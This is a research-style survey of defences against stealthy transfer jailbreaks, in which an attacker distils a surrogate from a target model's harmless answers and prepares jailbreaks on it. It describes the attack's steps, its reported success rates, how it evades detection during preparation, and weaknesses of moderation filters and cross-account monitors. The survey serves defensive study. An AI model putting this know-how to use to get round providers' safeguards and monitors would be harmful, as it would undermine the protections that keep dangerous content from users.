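# Defences against stealthy transfer jailbreaks: moderation, refusal training and the detection of surrogate models

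## What a stealthy transfer jailbreak is and where a provider can intervene

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model give an answer its developer meant it to refuse. Large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from vast amounts of text, and some of what they learn would help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add misuse safeguards, which the British government's AI Security Institute defines in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight models the same harmful requests twice, once plainly worded and once reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but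 results varied widely between models. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the reworked requests, possibly because they reject anything that looks like a jailbreak.

The two main kinds of safeguard are refusal training, which changes the model so that it declines harmful requests, and moderation, which adds separate checks without changing the model. Input moderation checks a request before the model answers, while an exchange classifier classifies the answer together with the request that produced it. Either kind of safeguard may stop a prompt that gets past the other.

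Most attackers can't see inside a commercial model and can only send requests and read the replies. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this black-box access in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. These attackers usually work by trial and error, sending a harmful request and rewording it after each refusal. Every failed attempt gives the provider another chance to detect them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might respond. An input classifier blocks and logs each harmful request. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in severe cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.

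In a transfer jailbreak, the attacker develops a prompt by trial and error on a surrogate model they control, out of the provider's sight, and then sends it to the target model, which they can reach only through requests. (Papers also call the surrogate a mirror, proxy, shadow or substitute model.) The method is older than chat assistants. NIST describes how researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a shadow model and applying what they learnt from it to the real system. According to several papers in NIST's review, attacks transfer because separately trained models learn similar boundaries between the inputs they treat one way and those they treat another. How well an attack transfers depends on the target's weaknesses and the surrogate's complexity.

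An attacker can make the surrogate resemble the target more closely through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (Mu, He and colleagues, 2024) named and first tested the attack that concerns a provider here, in which the attacker distils the target using only harmless questions. The provider sees only those questions and, later, the finished prompt. In this literature, stealth means how little of the attack the provider could have recognised.

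### The four points of intervention

Classifications of jailbreak defences tend to start from the harmful prompt. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences into six groups, from the model's training through checks on the input to guards on the finished exchange, but none covers a user's traffic before a harmful prompt exists. A classification of defences against stealthy transfer jailbreaks needs to include that earlier stage. The provider can act while the attacker collects ordinary answers, when the finished prompt arrives, inside the model before it answers or refuses, and as the model produces the answer.

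During the collection stage, while the attacker gathers answers, the provider can see the questions, its own replies and account records such as payment details, network addresses, timing and volume. None of the requests is harmful, so moderation has nothing to catch. The provider can instead check the identity of new accounts and look for misuse across many requests or accounts together, which papers call stateful defence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a company report on campaigns to copy its Claude models, gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis. Such a prompt is not suspicious on its own, but variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal a pattern.

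The provider can also make its answers less useful as training data, and Anthropic says it is developing measures to do this. Similarly, many recent models produce intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the provider can hide this reasoning from users (protected reasoning), so that anyone collecting the outputs gets only the answers.

However, existing cross-account monitors are not well suited to intervening at this point. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the more complete designs. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then converts the request into a numerical representation of its meaning and clusters it with similar requests from other accounts. When the sum of the highest scores in a cluster exceeds a threshold, a language model reads the related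 requests together and judges whether they form a campaign. Several weak signals can thus trigger a review that none would have triggered alone. But harmless general questions would score close to zero, so even a large cluster of them would not trigger a review. To detect a surrogate being built, a provider has to rely on volume, repetition and account records instead.

**Arrival.** The finished prompt is the first text with a harmful purpose that the provider receives, and input moderation can check it before the model starts to respond. The stealthy preparation does not disguise the prompt itself. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, the attack's key limitation is that the final prompts may still be detected.

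A separate moderator may also help because the surrogate imitates the model's answers to harmless questions. Those questions seldom trigger the moderator, so the answers reveal little about what it blocks, and the attacker has prepared a prompt against only part of the system. This advantage shrinks if the provider uses a moderation model that anyone can download, and only tests can show how well the moderator works.

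**Decision.** Inside the model, the provider can inspect the activations, the numerical states that the model computes as it processes a prompt, which no outside user can see. Refusal training also operates inside the model, but nobody has to inspect the activations for it to work. It is probably the safeguard most exposed to transfer, since a good surrogate reproduces the target's behaviour, including its refusals. Frequent retraining should help somewhat, because a surrogate built from last month's answers resembles last month's model. In the example of Clymer and colleagues, the developer adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data and updates both model and classifiers every 24 hours.

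A provider can also read the activations directly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to do this. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Running it takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over a stretch of consecutive tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so that one odd token could not get a whole conversation flagged. The probe keeps running while the model writes, so a provider can also use it at the next point of intervention.

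At the output stage, the provider has the prompt and a growing part of the reply, so it can use an exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the reply in batches of tokens together with the prompt, so the provider can stop an answer midway. Anthropic's earlier system, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced, used one classifier for inputs and another that read outputs without their inputs. The company moved away from that arrangement after testers found answers that looked harmless when classified without the question.

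The provider knows most about a transfer jailbreak at the output stage. However the attacker prepared the prompt, the attack succeeds only if the target model writes something harmful, and the provider can read what it writes. But checking every answer to every user is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the expense by screening all traffic with a cheap classifier and passing only suspicious exchanges (about a tenth of traffic in one version) to a stronger one.

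According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, providers increasingly deploy safety-trained models with input and output filters, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

### Three attacks that resemble it

*A noisy search* aims at the same result as a transfer jailbreak, a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse, but the attacker searches against the target instead of a surrogate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fixed prompts from dynamic methods, which change a prompt repeatedly in response to a live target, and tests only fixed prompts. A transfer jailbreak has features of both, because the attacker searches as long as in any dynamic method, but does so against the surrogate, so the provider sees what looks like a fixed prompt. Input moderation, refusal training and exchange classifiers apply to both noisy searches and transfer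 jailbreaks. Suspensions and bans that depend on repeated flags work much better against noisy searches, because the repeated attempts on the target trigger those flags.

*Task splitting* breaks a harmful project into parts that look harmless. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) distinguishes it from jailbreaking because no single answer has to be one the provider prohibits. The harm appears only when someone combines the answers, so an exchange classifier may have nothing to detect. Brown and colleagues tested a version that spread a cyberattack over several accounts. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught it only 20% of the time, but caught nearly every attack that split the task within one conversation.

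Monitoring across requests is a defence against both task splitting and the collection phase of a transfer jailbreak. Its main weakness in both cases is that a provider observes accounts, and one person can hold many. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) built a monitor that tracked requests across separate conversations and found that split tasks could often still get past it. Brown and colleagues had more encouraging results. Their monitor detected attacks earlier than a standard one, though the traffic was simulated and the advantage narrowed as the volume of innocent traffic grew. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts. This may also apply to transfer jailbreaks, since sending one well-prepared prompt many times makes an attacker easier to detect.

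*Capability copying* also uses distillation, but the attacker, typically a competing developer, wants the target's skills in its own model. Anthropic accused three AI companies of this in February 2026. Someone preparing a jailbreak uses the copy only as a tool, and it need not be good at programming or mathematics as long as prompts that work on it also work on the target. Such an attacker would probably need fewer answers and have less reason to concentrate heavily on a few valuable skills, which is one of the signs Anthropic looks for. Account checks, monitoring across requests and measures that make answers less useful as training data are relevant to both attacks. Input moderation and exchange classifiers do little against capability copying, because it need not involve any harmful requests.

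### How tests score an attack and a defence

Attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtained a harmful answer. A person or, more often, another language model judges which answers are harmful, so the rate depends on the judge's accuracy. Maple and colleagues found that language-model judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, which makes attacks look stronger than they are. Some studies instead count universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain, such as biological weapons. Researchers set different thresholds for this. Timm and colleagues require an attack success rate above 75% in at least one domain.

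Stealth is usually measured as the number of flagged requests per harmful goal, including requests made during preparation as well as the final attempt. This number depends on the detector as much as on the attack, so a weak detector makes any attack look stealthy.

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests or accounts that a defence wrongly flags. Companies sometimes instead publish a flag rate, the share of real traffic that their system flags, rightly or wrongly. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their final system is a flag rate. The false positive rate can be no higher than the flag rate if the classifier is more likely to flag a harmful exchange than a harmless one.

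An adaptive evaluation is a test in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. The idea comes from earlier work on image classifiers, where published defences often failed when tested more closely. NIST cites one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another that circumvented thirteen defences. The second study recommended that researchers design attacks against each new defence instead of trying only well-known ones.

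This invented example uses all four measures. A provider tests its moderator and its model against prompts prepared on a surrogate, one for each of 100 harmful goals. The moderator flags and blocks 30. Of the 70 prompts that get through, the model refuses 25 and answers 45, and the judge scores all 45 answers as harmful. The attack success rate is 45%, with 0.3 flagged requests per goal. The provider then runs 100,000 legitimate requests through the same moderator, which flags 200 of them, a false positive rate of 0.2%. If all these requests had arrived on one day, staff would have had 230 flags to review, 30 of them for real attacks.

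Now the provider makes the evaluation adaptive by letting the testers learn how the moderator works and revise their prompts. Of the 100 prompts, the moderator flags 5, the model again refuses 25, and 70 get harmful answers. The attack success rate has risen to 70%, and flagged requests have fallen to 0.05 per goal. The false positive rate is still 0.2% because the legitimate requests are the same. The provider could catch some of the missed prompts by making the moderator stricter, but it would then wrongly flag more than the current 200 legitimate requests.

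## Controlled experiments on transfer between models

Mu and colleagues tested their attack on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, both now several generations old. They took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set, and 60 from StrongReject, whose requests are more specific and closer to what a real attacker might ask. For each request, they used the surrogate to prepare three prompts, sent all three to the target, and counted the attack as successful if at least one got a harmful answer.

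The most successful variant of the attack got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to 92% of the AdvBench requests. A quieter variant, which used a different search method and trained on 1,000 harmless answers instead of 20,000, reached 80%. Most of this success came from copying the target. The same two searches, run on an open model that had not been trained on the target's answers, produced prompts that succeeded on 0% and 32% of requests respectively.

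GPT-4o mini was much harder to break. The search method behind the 92% result got harmful answers to 2% of the same 50 requests, and the other method got them to at most 50%. On the 60 StrongReject requests, neither method exceeded 5%. A smaller test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku combined the prompts with a second known attack and succeeded 52% of the time, but this fell to 26% when the model also received a default system message (standing instructions that precede the conversation).

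The samples are small. The 92% rate is 46 successes in 50 requests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%. The interval for the quieter variant is about 67% to 89%, so the difference between the two may be due to chance. The 5% rate on StrongReject is three successes in 60, with an interval of about 2% to 14%.

These intervals allow only for chance in the choice of requests, but the result also depends on the judge. The 92% comes from a classifier, Llama Guard 3, while a cruder judge that looks for stock refusal phrases counted 52%. The cruder judge has its own problems, since it counted successes for about a tenth of the harmful requests sent to GPT-4o mini with no attack, where the classifier found none.

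The result also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the surrogate. With a second training method and the same 20,000 questions, the 92% fell to 0%, while the best results against GPT-4o mini rose to 60% on AdvBench and 10% on StrongReject. The researchers also tried five open models as starting points. With four of them, the prompts worked on the surrogate for at least 96% of requests but on GPT-3.5 Turbo for none. Success on a surrogate therefore poorly predicts success on the target, so an attacker has to send finished prompts to the provider to test whether a surrogate is useful.

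### What the provider could have detected

Mu and colleagues measured stealth by counting the requests that Prompt Guard, a small filter Meta released in July 2024, classed as jailbreaks. They did the same for an attack that searches directly against the target. The table gives the average counts per harmful request, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target.

| Attack | Preparatory questions | Of these, flagged | Attack prompts | Of these, flagged | Success |
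|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search on the target | 0 | 0 | 140.4 | 27.4 | 84% |
| Quieter variant | 20 | 0.0 | 3 | 1.5 | 80% |
| Most successful variant | 400 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.0 | 92% |

This filter flagged very few questions during the preparation, about five of 20,000 in the most successful variant. Nearly all of the 20,000 were harmless, so this also gives a rough false positive rate of 0.03%. Real users would probably trigger the filter more often, because their requests are more varied than these plain instructions.

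Llama Guard 3, a different detector, rated 78 of the same 20,000 questions as harmful, or 1.6 per harmful request instead of 0.1. On a single account, 78 flags might have been enough to trigger the escalating penalties in Clymer and colleagues' example, although a flag rate of 0.4% may not look unusual for a busy customer. The volume would not have stood out much either, since Mu and colleagues put the cost of 20,000 answers at about $3 and the distillation campaigns that providers have reported were much larger.

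The finished prompts were far easier to detect. In the most successful variant, which used three prompts for each of 50 requests, Prompt Guard flagged at least 148 of the 150 prompts. The exact number is uncertain because the published average is rounded. Prompt Guard only counted the prompts it flagged and did not block them, and the attack succeeded on 92% of requests. If it had blocked every flagged prompt, the attack could have succeeded on at most two requests, or 4%.

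Blocking would have done less against the quieter variant, where the filter flagged half the prompts. The paper does not report whether the flagged prompts were the ones that worked, so the following estimates assume that flags and successes were unrelated. If only one of the three prompts worked for each successful request, blocking would have cut the success rate from 80% to about 40%. If all three worked, blocking would have stopped a request only when the filter flagged all three, or one time in eight, and the success rate would have fallen to about 70%.

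Both calculations assume an attacker who does not adapt to the filter. But the provider could also have used a stronger filter, and the next section covers tests of such filters. Mu and colleagues list as a limitation that their method avoids detection during the search but that they did not address detection of the final prompt, so the experiment leaves open how well a content filter would work against that prompt.

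### Similarity between models as an explanation

Mu and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for why learning from harmless answers should make a surrogate more useful. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer one in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They suggest that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in how a model represents text internally, so models with similar representations should fail on the same prompts.

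One experiment tested transfer between 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 10,329 adversarial inputs (33 known jailbreak techniques applied to 313 harmful requests) and gave ten answers to each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A jailbreak's strength on the source model was its average score over the ten answers. A jailbreak counted as a success on the target model if at least one of its ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

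To measure similarity, the researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts. For each one, they found the 100 other prompts whose representations in model A were closest to its own, and did the same in model B. If G_A and G_B are the two resulting sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity of the models is

|G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

The measure is 0 if the models share no neighbouring pairs and 1 if they share all of them. Because every prompt is harmless, refusals do not directly affect it.

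The researchers then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first model than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Strength predicted success well for every highly similar pair of models and for some dissimilar pairs. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

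This part of the study indicates which prompts will transfer but gives much less information about how many will, because AUROC does not measure attack success rate. Two similar models could both refuse nearly every prompt, and the few that broke one would still tend to break the other.

The distillation experiments are more direct evidence. Angell and colleagues trained each of three models on harmless answers from a model of a different family. The similarity between copy and original rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Prompts that were strong on the copy then worked more often on the original, at every threshold used to define a strong prompt. This held for existing jailbreaks and for new ones prepared on the copy, even though the copy had never learnt from the original's response to a harmful request. All the originals were open models without moderation,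 so the result concerns refusal training alone.

### Whether the fault lies in representations or in safety training

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks stem from problems in a model's representations, not just from safety training that fails to cover unusual inputs, which is one common explanation. They also conclude that strengthening the safeguards trained into a model cannot fix these problems, and they recommend external classifiers instead.

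The experiments by Angell and colleagues show that distillation increases transfer, but they don't establish that greater representational similarity is the reason. Distillation also gives the copy the original's style and way of answering, and the study does not separate these effects. In all three pairs, similarity rose sharply and levelled off early in training, while transfer changed somewhat differently. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at only one layer of the model. That may be right, but it would still leave the link between similarity and transfer unproven.

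Earlier work gives more cause for doubt. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested jailbreaks that add a nonsensical string to a harmful request on 13 open models. Transfer was unreliable, especially to models whose developers had used preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. Meade and colleagues generated new strings on the sets of models that had given the most transferable ones in earlier research, but these strings caused no increase in harmful answers from three of the preference-trained models. Transfer failed even between the two sizes of Llama 2 Chat they tested, although one would expect models from the same family to represent text in similar ways.

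Researchers also made a copy of Llama 2 7B Chat, a preference-trained model, by training its base model, Llama 2 7B, on its answers. The base model had no safety training. The copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plainly worded harmful requests on average, compared with 0% for the original. But jailbreaks for the copy took far less effort to find and worked more often. Since both models started from the same base, the difference must come from how each was trained afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that better safety training can't help.

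However, Meade and colleagues tested only one attack method and stopped each search after 24 hours. They also studied transfer mostly between models that nobody had deliberately made alike. Mu and colleagues used the same type of jailbreak in one variant, and its success rate rose from 0% without copying to 92% with it. Unreliable transfer between unrelated models therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who has built a surrogate for the purpose.

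In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of transfer in the models' internal activations. They generated 10,000 strings for each of four open models and related their success to the refusal direction, which is a model's average activations on harmful prompts minus its average activations on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppresses refusals. Strings transferred more often when the harmful request alone was only weakly aligned with the refusal direction, and when the string moved the activations far in the opposite direction. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation.

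This supports Angell and colleagues in one respect, because the cause is visible in the representations. But safety training presumably shapes the refusal direction. If so, a flaw in the representations and a gap in the training may be two descriptions of the same problem, and a developer could work on it through training.

Ball and colleagues also found that strings from Llama 3.2, the more strongly safety-trained model, worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than strings from Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2. Angell and colleagues' analysis could not have detected this asymmetry, because their measure of similarity is the same in both directions and they averaged the two directions of transfer.

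This asymmetry helps the provider if surrogates tend to be weaker than their targets, and some evidence suggests they are. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a distilled copy of the medical model Meditron-7B gave unsafe answers to 65.28% of harmful prompts, against 48.88% for the original. Copying a model's answers does not necessarily copy its refusals. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how a prompt that works on the source model can fail on the target. In its example, the target gave the words carrying the harmful intent twice as much weight as the source model did, so the text meant to distract from them no longer worked.

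*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models trained on 25 different data recipes. Its transfer ratio is calculated from the 10% of prompts that most affect one model, by dividing another model's average vulnerability to those prompts by the first model's. A ratio of 1 means the prompts affect both models equally. The ratio averaged 0.931 for models with the same recipe and 0.918 for models with different recipes, so the strongest jailbreaks transferred almost completely and sharing a recipe made little difference. Much of this transfer occurs because some jailbreak techniques and some harmful requests work on nearly every model. After the researchers removed those two effects, the average agreement between models fell to 0.421 for the same recipe and 0.365 for different ones.

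So the strength of a jailbreak seems to matter more than similarity of training, and models with identical training still have weaknesses of their own. A provider can conclude, more narrowly than Angell and colleagues do, that an attacker can improve transfer by copying harmless answers, but that the target's safety training affects how much this helps. Mu and colleagues recommend training on more diverse safety data. The case for external classifiers doesn't depend on what causes the vulnerability, because a surrogate built from harmless answers reveals little about the classifiers.

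### Defences that transfer

If similar models share weaknesses, they may also benefit from the same defences. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested this on 82 models from 24 providers, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could not inspect the internals of most of these models, so they measured similarity from answers alone. They sent every model the same questions, converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning, and calculated the average distance between each pair of models' answers. They call the resulting map of models a behavioural geometry.

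A model's position on this map was a good predictor of its vulnerability to jailbreaks. Combined with the results of 50 test attacks, it identified the most vulnerable quarter of models almost as well as a full evaluation with 2,622 attacks. Answers to harmless questions were about as informative as answers to a typical category of harmful ones. This fits the finding that harmless answers can help an attacker, although the pattern may only reflect that some developers' models are both safer and different in style.

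The defence in this study was an example of an attack followed by a refusal, which the researchers placed before every prompt. They chose the best of 220 examples for each of 23 models and then tested it on other models. A defence chosen for one model helped another less when the two were further apart on the map. Using the defence from the nearest model reduced the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for a defence from another model by the same provider. This 4.1-point advantage shrank to 0.9 when the researchers used a language model as the judge instead of a search for refusal phrases. Defences chosen for three representative models achieved nearly all of the benefit of the full 23.

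However, the defence was crude. It reduced the share of harmless requests that models answered from 73% to 41%, or from 68% to 47% according to the language-model judge. On held-out attacks, harmful answers fell by about as much as wrongly refused requests rose, so the defence seems to have made models more reluctant to answer in general. Helm and colleagues' evidence that defences transfer is useful to a provider protecting many versions of a model, but the experiment needs repeating with a defence practical enough to deploy.

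*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) trained detectors on one model's answers and tested them on another's. The best result, an AUROC of 0.95, was between two small Qwen models. Results were less consistent between more distant models, and detectors trained on answers from the small model DistilGPT2 scored between 0.62 and 0.82. A provider that replaces its model may therefore have to retrain any detector trained on the old model's answers.

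Transfer between models may also help providers catch the finished prompt. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether a small model can serve as an early check by answering the prompt first. If its answer is harmful, the provider can block the prompt before the main model responds. This requires jailbreaks to transfer from the main model to the small one. Transfer seems easier in that direction, since attacks developed on stronger models in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) often also worked on smaller ones. A prompt from a surrogate has already worked on one model besides the target, which may make it more likely to work on a third, but Mu and colleagues' failed surrogates suggest that providers can't rely on this.

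### Tests on commercial models of 2025 and 2026

No published experiment appears to have built a surrogate from the harmless answers of a commercial model released in 2025 or 2026 and then attacked that model. The 92% and 80% results, and the 2% on GPT-4o mini, therefore have no equivalent for these newer models. The nearest evidence comes from tests in which the attacker prepared prompts on an existing open model instead of copying the target.

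*JailBound* (2026) covers the widest range of commercial targets. Its average attack success rates were lowest for Anthropic's models and highest for Google's. Newer models were not always safer, as the success rate was 47.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 36.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) found Claude Haiku 4.5 the most resistant of its targets but still reported a success rate of 52.4%, more than twice the figure in *JailBound*. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested attacks hidden in images. The attack had almost no effect on GPT-5 and reduced the number of harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

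| Target | Study | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *JailBound* | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | *JailBound* | 20.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | *JailBound* | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | *JailBound* | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | *JailBound* | 47.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | *ContextualJailbreak* | 70% of 40 selected attacks |
| GPT-5 (image attack) | *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* | 26% (24% with no attack) |
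| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (image attack) | *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* | 20% (30% with no attack) |

These rates are not comparable, because the studies used different attacks, requests and judges. The 70% in *ContextualJailbreak* is the most misleading if read as an ordinary attack success rate. The researchers tested only the 40 attacks that had received the highest possible harm score on an open model, so 70% is the share of those attacks that carried over, not the share of harmful goals that an attacker could achieve. The figure falls to 22.5% if only answers with the top harm score count. In the image study, 24% and 30% of requests were scored as successes before any attack, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of what the attack added.

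Distillation increased transfer in experiments by Mu and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues, so an attacker who first copied one of these newer models might do better than the table suggests. How much better is unknown, and none of these models is now its developer's newest. The results also don't show which safeguard stopped the failed prompts. *JailBound* mentions safety training and safeguards added at deployment as possible reasons for the differences between providers, but its experiments could not separate their effects.

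## Red-team tests of input and output moderation

Even if an attacker prepares a jailbreak in secret, the provider can read the final prompt and the model's answer. How much protection this gives depends on the filter. Since Mu and colleagues' experiment, Anthropic has built much stronger filters than the one they used and offered hundreds of people money to break them. Such red-team tests, in which people attack a system at its developer's invitation, are the best public evidence of how well moderation works against a finished jailbreak. None was designed to test prompts prepared on a distilled copy of the target, so they provide only indirect evidence about stealthy transfer jailbreaks.

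### Early filters

Perplexity checks were a response to jailbreaks that add a nonsensical string to a harmful request. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

where p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and random characters score very high, so a provider can block anything above a threshold. But perplexity measures strangeness, which is a poor guide to harm. A harmful prompt in fluent prose passes, while an innocent fragment of code or a message in a rare language may not.

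Perturbation checks exploit another weakness of the same strings, which often stop working if a few characters change. The provider makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If the model refuses most of the copies, the provider refuses the original too. This multiplies the computation needed for every request. The check also fails in principle against a prompt that works through its meaning, because changing a few characters leaves the meaning intact.

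Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta released in 2023, is a language model fine-tuned to sort requests and answers into categories of harmful content. A content classifier like this fails when the target model can work out a harmful meaning that the classifier can't. Prompt Guard, the filter that Mu and colleagues used, estimates whether a text has the form of a jailbreak, whatever its subject. It fails when a prompt doesn't resemble the jailbreaks in its training data, which may be why it caught far fewer prompts in Mu and colleagues' quieter variant, which did not use nonsensical strings. Anyone can download both classifiers, so an attacker can test prompts against them in private.

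### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic focused on a much narrower subject, the knowledge needed to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company turned written rules into a filter. The rules, called a constitution, list restricted content, such as how to purify a restricted chemical, and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry. The permitted list helps the filter learn where the restricted subject ends, so it blocks fewer harmless questions.

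Next, the researchers generate training data with a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The model writes requests that cover all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers remove accidental refusals and multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A separate automated process invents new attacks, including long conversations, and outside contractors supply harmless text.

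Stealthy attackers who prepare on a surrogate model leave the provider no failed attempts to train on. Synthetic data lets the provider train on attacks it has never received, and when the provider identifies a new danger, it can edit the rules and generate new examples.

Sharma and colleagues used this data to train two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to label a whole prompt as harmful or harmless. The output classifier has a harder task because users expect answers to appear word by word. It therefore estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If this estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

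To train it, the researchers took answers labelled y = 1 (harmful) or y = 0 (harmless) and minimised

loss = λ × L_next + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

Here p_t is the prediction after token t, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, with weight λ, and it keeps the classifier from specialising too far. The prediction itself changes during training:

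p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

where s_t is the score after token t. At first ω is 0, so each token's score counts separately, which makes training stable. Over the first three quarters of training ω rises to 1, and the prediction becomes the highest score so far. This matches how the filter works in use. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The low third score makes no difference, because the system has already stopped at the second.

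A filter of this kind could still stop an answer only after the user has read the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues checked this with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer blocked by the output classifier at the token where the classifier would have stopped it, and a language model judged whether the remaining text was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

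### The human and automated tests of 2025

Anthropic's January 2025 results come from two systems with different strengths. The human test used a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to look for a universal jailbreak that would obtain answers to ten weapons questions. About 183 took an active part over two months, for rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and so describes it as more than 3,000 hours. It explained the system's architecture to participants, which made the test adaptive, and for most of the programme it let them submit a second time after telling them which answers had passed.

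Participants submitted 113 reports. None obtained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine reached that level on more than six questions. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unguarded model, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all of their reports. One report had seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a software error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

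The prototype withstood sustained attack, but it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, a rate no provider could accept. The test therefore did not show that a usable filter could withstand such an attack.

The test also provides little evidence about an attacker who needs only one answer. Mu and colleagues prepared separate prompts for each harmful request, so a transfer jailbreak need not be universal. The number of successful reports against the prototype ranged from four for the most resistant question to more than 30 for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon involves many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them. They illustrated this with a process of 50 independent steps, in which the attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step after a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance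 after a half-detailed one. If the filter reduces 40% of the answers to half detail, the chance of completing the process falls by a factor of roughly 100,000. The researchers stress that this is an illustration, and a real attacker could often recover from a failed step by asking again.

The prototype also gives some indication of what each layer contributes. The researchers took a random tenth of the participants' prompts and ran them through different versions of the system:

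| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | about 16% |
| With refusal training | about 14% |
| With refusal training and the input classifier | 2% |
| With refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safeguards gave few answers that counted as harmful, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the filter. Refusal training made little difference on these prompts, but participants wrote them to defeat the complete system, so the result doesn't measure how well refusal training works in general.

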